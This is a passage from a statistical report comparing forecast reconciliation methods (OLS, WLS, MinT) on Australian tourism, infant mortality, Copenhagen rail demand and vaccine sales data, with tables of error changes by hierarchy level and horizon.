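MinT(Shrink) beats OLS in both hierarchies, though bottom-up and WLS do slightly better. OLS again does the most harm to small series, raising the MSE by 21.3% for the "other" purpose of travel and by 12.5% for Tasmania, compared with 1.0% and 0.2% for MinT(Shrink).

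The failure of MinT(Sample) in the state hierarchy is surprising. The hierarchy has a single incoherence, so the method needs only one coefficient per series, and it has at least 120 months of data to estimate them. It lowered the MSE by 3.7% in the training period. If the errors were normal and independent over time, noise in the estimated weights would have reduced that gain to about 2% on new data. Instead, MinT(Sample) made the test forecasts 2.5% worse. Chance may have played a part, but the relationship between the errors and the incoherence probably also differed between the training and test periods.

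### Monthly tourism in 112 series

Nguyen and colleagues use the same survey and period but divide the country further, into 7 states and territories, 27 zones and 77 regions. They forecast up to twelve months ahead, using ARIMA and exponential smoothing (ETS) for the base forecasts. The next table shows the relative change in MSE for the ARIMA base forecasts. The last column uses the average MSE over all twelve horizons.

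| Level | Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 1–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | OLS | 0.0% | +0.7% | −0.1% | +2.4% | +1.2% | +0.7% |
| | WLS | +23.5% | +31.4% | +25.3% | +38.6% | +27.9% | +28.2% |
| | MinT(Shrink) | +13.9% | +20.2% | +12.7% | +24.0% | +16.5% | +16.1% |
| States | OLS | −4.4% | −5.7% | −3.2% | −6.3% | −4.9% | −4.5% |
| | WLS | +4.5% | +5.5% | +7.2% | +6.0% | +4.9% | +5.9% |
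| | MinT(Shrink) | +0.2% | +0.4% | +1.4% | −0.3% | −0.2% | +0.4% |
| Zones | OLS | −6.3% | −7.7% | −7.2% | −7.3% | −6.7% | −6.8% |
| | WLS | −3.8% | −5.1% | −4.8% | −4.1% | −4.4% | −4.2% |
| | MinT(Shrink) | −6.4% | −8.0% | −7.8% | −7.2% | −7.1% | −7.2% |
| Regions | OLS | −4.3% | −5.1% | −4.7% | −5.3% | −4.1% | −4.8% |
| | WLS | −3.5% | −4.1% | −4.1% | −4.2% | −3.4% | −4.0% |
| | MinT(Shrink) | −4.7% | −5.9% | −5.9% | −6.0% | −5.0% | −5.7% |
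| All 112 series | OLS | −2.7% | −3.0% | −2.5% | −2.3% | −2.0% | −2.4% |
| | WLS | +10.6% | +14.2% | +12.5% | +18.4% | +14.1% | +13.7% |
| | MinT(Shrink) | +4.6% | +7.1% | +4.5% | +9.3% | +6.6% | +6.0% |

OLS has the lowest total error at all twelve horizons. It is guaranteed never to have a higher total error than the base forecasts, but it is not guaranteed to beat MinT. The two methods differ most at the top of the hierarchy, where OLS leaves the national forecast almost unchanged and MinT makes it much worse. For the regions, MinT has a lower error than OLS at every horizon, but never by more than 1.4 percentage points.

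The results with ETS follow the same pattern, except that OLS also wins for the zones:

| Relative change in MSE, 1–12 months | OLS | WLS | MinT(Shrink) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | −0.4% | +15.7% | +10.4% |
| States | −0.2% | +4.9% | +2.3% |
| Zones | −3.5% | −2.2% | −3.2% |
| Regions | −2.9% | −2.6% | −3.2% |
| All 112 series | −1.1% | +8.3% | +4.8% |

The gap between OLS and MinT over all series has no steady trend across forecast horizons. With ARIMA, it is 7.3 percentage points at one month, 11.5 at nine months and 8.6 at twelve. With ETS, it falls from 6.5 points at one month to 3.2 at four months, then rises to 7.9 at twelve.

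The choice of forecasting model mattered more than the choice between OLS and no reconciliation. Unreconciled ETS forecasts had a total MSE 5.5% lower than unreconciled ARIMA forecasts, and they were also more accurate than ARIMA forecasts reconciled by OLS.

Both methods also did much worse than a ridge regression version of information combination, which regresses every series on all the base forecasts. This version lowered the total MSE by 9.9% with ARIMA and 7.0% with ETS, and improved the national forecast by 6.3% and 7.0%. Without shrinkage, the same kind of regression raised the total MSE by 341% with ARIMA and 2,778% with ETS.

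### How one large series decides the ranking

The national series accounts for 48% of the summed squared error of the ARIMA forecasts, averaged over the twelve horizons. The seven states account for 24%, the 27 zones for 16% and the 77 regions for 13%. MinT's loss of accuracy at the national level therefore outweighs its gains for more than a hundred smaller series.

The next table uses two other weightings that are just as defensible. The first leaves out the national series, and the second weights each level's percentage change by its number of series.

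| Relative change in MSE, 1–12 months | ARIMA: OLS | ARIMA: MinT(Shrink) | ETS: OLS | ETS: MinT(Shrink) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all series | −2.4% | +6.0% | −1.1% | +4.8% |
| Sum without the national series | −5.3% | −3.4% | −1.8% | −0.7% |
| Levels weighted by number of series | −5.2% | −5.5% | −2.8% | −2.7% |

Without the national series, MinT improves on the base forecasts but still trails OLS because it performs poorly for the states. In the last row, the two methods are practically tied. Based on these results, a national tourism office would choose OLS, while a firm that runs hotels in many regions would slightly prefer MinT.

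Scale also affects the comparison across horizons. From one month to twelve months ahead, the MSE of the ARIMA forecasts rises by 43% for the national series but by only 7% for the average region, so the national series' share of the summed squared error grows from 45% to 50%.

### Why MinT makes the national forecast worse

If MinT used the true covariance matrix, it would not make the forecasts of any series less accurate on average. The 16% increase in the national MSE therefore means that the estimated matrix poorly described the errors in the test years.

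Using one-step errors at long horizons cannot be the main reason, because MinT already raises the national MSE by 13.9% one month ahead, where the assumption W_h = k_hW₁ plays no part. The uneven growth of the errors does show that this assumption is false for these data.

Weighting by variance seems to reduce accuracy in this hierarchy. Noise in the estimated correlations cannot fully explain the loss, because WLS estimates no correlations yet does worse than MinT at every level and horizon, with both ARIMA and ETS. Using the correlations helps here. The national forecast has by far the largest error variance, so WLS gives it the least weight and changes it a lot. Much of that variance may come from shocks shared with the regions, which MinT(Shrink) accounts for only partly because it shrinks the covariances. In the 43-series simulations, by contrast, accounting for the variances brought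 most of the gain.

Such a mistake does more harm when the regional forecasts are weak. Adding up the 77 regional ARIMA forecasts gives a national forecast with an MSE 59% higher than that of the direct forecast. The increase is 34% with ETS, which Nguyen and colleagues suggest copes better with the trends or seasonal patterns in these data. MinT shows the same pattern, raising the national MSE by 16% with ARIMA and by 10% with ETS.

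The two small hierarchies fit this account. In both, the sum of the state forecasts was slightly more accurate than the direct national forecast, so moving the national forecast towards that sum did little harm and usually helped. The two studies differ in hierarchy depth, but Wickramasuriya also treated seasonality differently, which may have contributed.

MinT(Shrink) failed in the same way on the unemployment data described earlier, where it also made the national forecast much worse.

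### Infant mortality up to twenty years ahead

*Reconciling forecasts of infant mortality rates at national and sub-national levels* has the longest horizons of these comparisons. It uses 27 annual Australian series from 1933 to 2003, covering the whole country, the two sexes, eight regions, and each sex in each region. ARIMA models fitted to data up to 1983 produced the first forecasts, one to twenty years ahead, and each later set used one more year of data.

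The paper compares OLS with a method it calls GLS, which is WLS in this report's terms because it uses the variances of one-step errors but not their correlations. The table shows the relative change in RMSE.

| Level | Method | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | OLS | −2% | −3% | −24% | −10% |
| | WLS | −4% | +1% | +4% | +55% |
| Regions | OLS | −6% | −11% | −15% | −27% |
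| | WLS | −14% | −24% | −28% | −44% |
| Sex by region | OLS | −22% | −24% | −26% | −28% |
| | WLS | −27% | −33% | −37% | −43% |

Here the differences grow with the horizon. For the regions, the RMSE of WLS is 8% lower than that of OLS at one year, 16% lower at ten years and 23% lower at twenty. At the national level, WLS is slightly more accurate than OLS at one year but much less accurate at the longer horizons. The ten-year figures are more reliable than the twenty-year ones because they use eleven forecasts of each series rather than one.

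Most of the error is bias, because infant mortality fell faster than the models predicted and nearly all the forecasts were too high. For the regional base forecasts, the average error is about 90% as large as the average absolute error. If nearly every forecast misses in the same direction, the variances of past one-year errors are little help in predicting which forecasts will have the largest errors ten years ahead.

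Bias also helps explain why WLS was more accurate at the regional level and OLS at the national level. The regional forecasts were much too high and the national forecast only slightly too high. Both methods lowered the regional forecasts, and WLS did so more accurately. But under WLS the regional forecasts also raised the national forecast. The average national error was about 20% larger than that of the base forecasts under WLS and about 30% smaller under OLS.

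The paper reports that WLS was the most accurate method on average across all levels, the opposite of the tourism result. Part of the reason is that mortality is a rate, not a count. The national rate is an average of regional rates, so it has the smallest errors in the hierarchy, and the largest errors are in places with few births. The OLS forecasts differed most from the base forecasts for the Northern Territory and the Australian Capital Territory, which have small populations. Averaging over these series favors methods that are accurate for small regions, whereas the summed squared error used for tourism favors methods that are accurate for the national total.

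When the series are rates, the entries of S are each group's share of the population at risk instead of zeros and ones, and the forecaster has to predict those shares as well. Replacing the predicted shares with the actual ones lowered the mean absolute error of the national OLS forecasts by 27%, averaged over the horizons, but made almost no difference to the regional forecasts.

Reconciliation did less well on prediction intervals. At the 80% level, the unreconciled forecasts had the most accurate intervals on average, and OLS improved the intervals only for the bottom-level series. The paper did not construct intervals for WLS because the uncertainty in its covariance matrix is difficult to measure.

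### Longer samples favour GLS

In the comparisons described earlier, MinT(Shrink) performed better than OLS on electricity generation, which had more training data and fewer incoherences, but worse on unemployment.

*Hierarchical Forecast Reconciliation for Urban Rail Transit Demand Prediction under Operational Disruptions* (Nguyen, Fazlagic and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample, a year of smart-card data from 12 stations of the Copenhagen S-train in 20-minute intervals. The 132 bottom-level series count trips from each station to each other station. Another 24 series count the departures from each station and the resulting arrivals at each station. One neural network forecast the station totals and another forecast the trips between stations. The table shows the relative change in MSE for forecasts one interval ahead, over 2,852 test intervals.

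| Method | Pairs of stations | Station totals | All 156 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | −0.3% | −0.4% | −0.4% |
| WLS | −0.6% | −1.0% | −0.9% |
| MinT(Shrink) | −1.8% | −2.2% | −2.0% |
| MinT(Sample) | −2.3% | −2.7% | −2.6% |

MinT beats OLS at both levels, and correlations account for almost four-fifths of the difference between OLS and MinT(Sample). Shrinkage slightly reduces the gain, as expected when the sample is large enough to estimate the correlations well.

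The gains are still small, and better weights alone would probably not increase them much. A neural reconciliation method lowered the MSE for pairs of stations by 2% when it used station forecasts and by 34% when it was given the actual station totals. Forecasters don't have those totals in advance, but the difference suggests that the quality of the station forecasts limits what reconciliation can achieve. The gains tended to be larger when the station and pair forecasts disagreed more, which happened more often during train delays and cancellations.

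The rail study provides less evidence about longer horizons. Nguyen, Fazlagic and colleagues estimated a separate sample covariance matrix for each horizon, up to six intervals (two hours) ahead. This version of MinT had a higher MSE than the neural method at all six horizons. They did not include OLS or a version of MinT with one-step errors, so the experiment cannot show whether the separate matrices were worth estimating.

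Wickramasuriya's state hierarchy shows that a large sample does not guarantee that GLS will be more accurate than OLS. MinT also relies on future errors resembling past ones, which may be more likely over one year of train journeys than over two decades of tourism.

### Vaccine sales and the pandemic

Past errors can also lose their relevance suddenly. Angam, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Forecast reconciliation for vaccine supply chain optimization*, compared reconciliation methods on monthly sales by the drug company GSK. Their hierarchy has 3 commercial segments, 10 product families and 16 products. They fitted ARIMA models to data up to 2017 to forecast 2018 and 2019, then to data up to 2019 to forecast the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021.

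The pandemic made sales much harder to predict in two of the three commercial segments. The scaled RMSE of the base forecasts doubled from 0.30 to 0.61 in one segment and rose from 1.23 to 1.83 in another. It fell slightly in the third.

Angam and colleagues compared OLS, WLS by structure, WLS by variance and MinT. They concluded from statistical tests that MinT and WLS by structure performed best, and both improved on the base forecasts. Like OLS, WLS by structure does not use past forecast errors to set its weights, so a pandemic cannot make them out of date.

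### Which differences could be due to chance?

Few of these studies test whether OLS and GLS differ by more than chance would produce. The t-tests of Hyndman and colleagues compare OLS only with older methods. The vaccine study does test a range of reconciliation methods, but on 29 series from one company. Nguyen and colleagues report average errors for the 112 tourism series without significance tests.

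MinT beats OLS for the tourism regions at all twelve horizons, with both ARIMA and ETS. These 24 results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from the same twelve years of test data and the forecast periods overlap. The regional differences are also small, averaging 1.0 percentage point with ARIMA and 0.3 with ETS. At the national level, OLS beats MinT by 15 points with ARIMA and 11 with ETS. This difference is harder to attribute to chance, but it also comes from a single country's tourism over one period.
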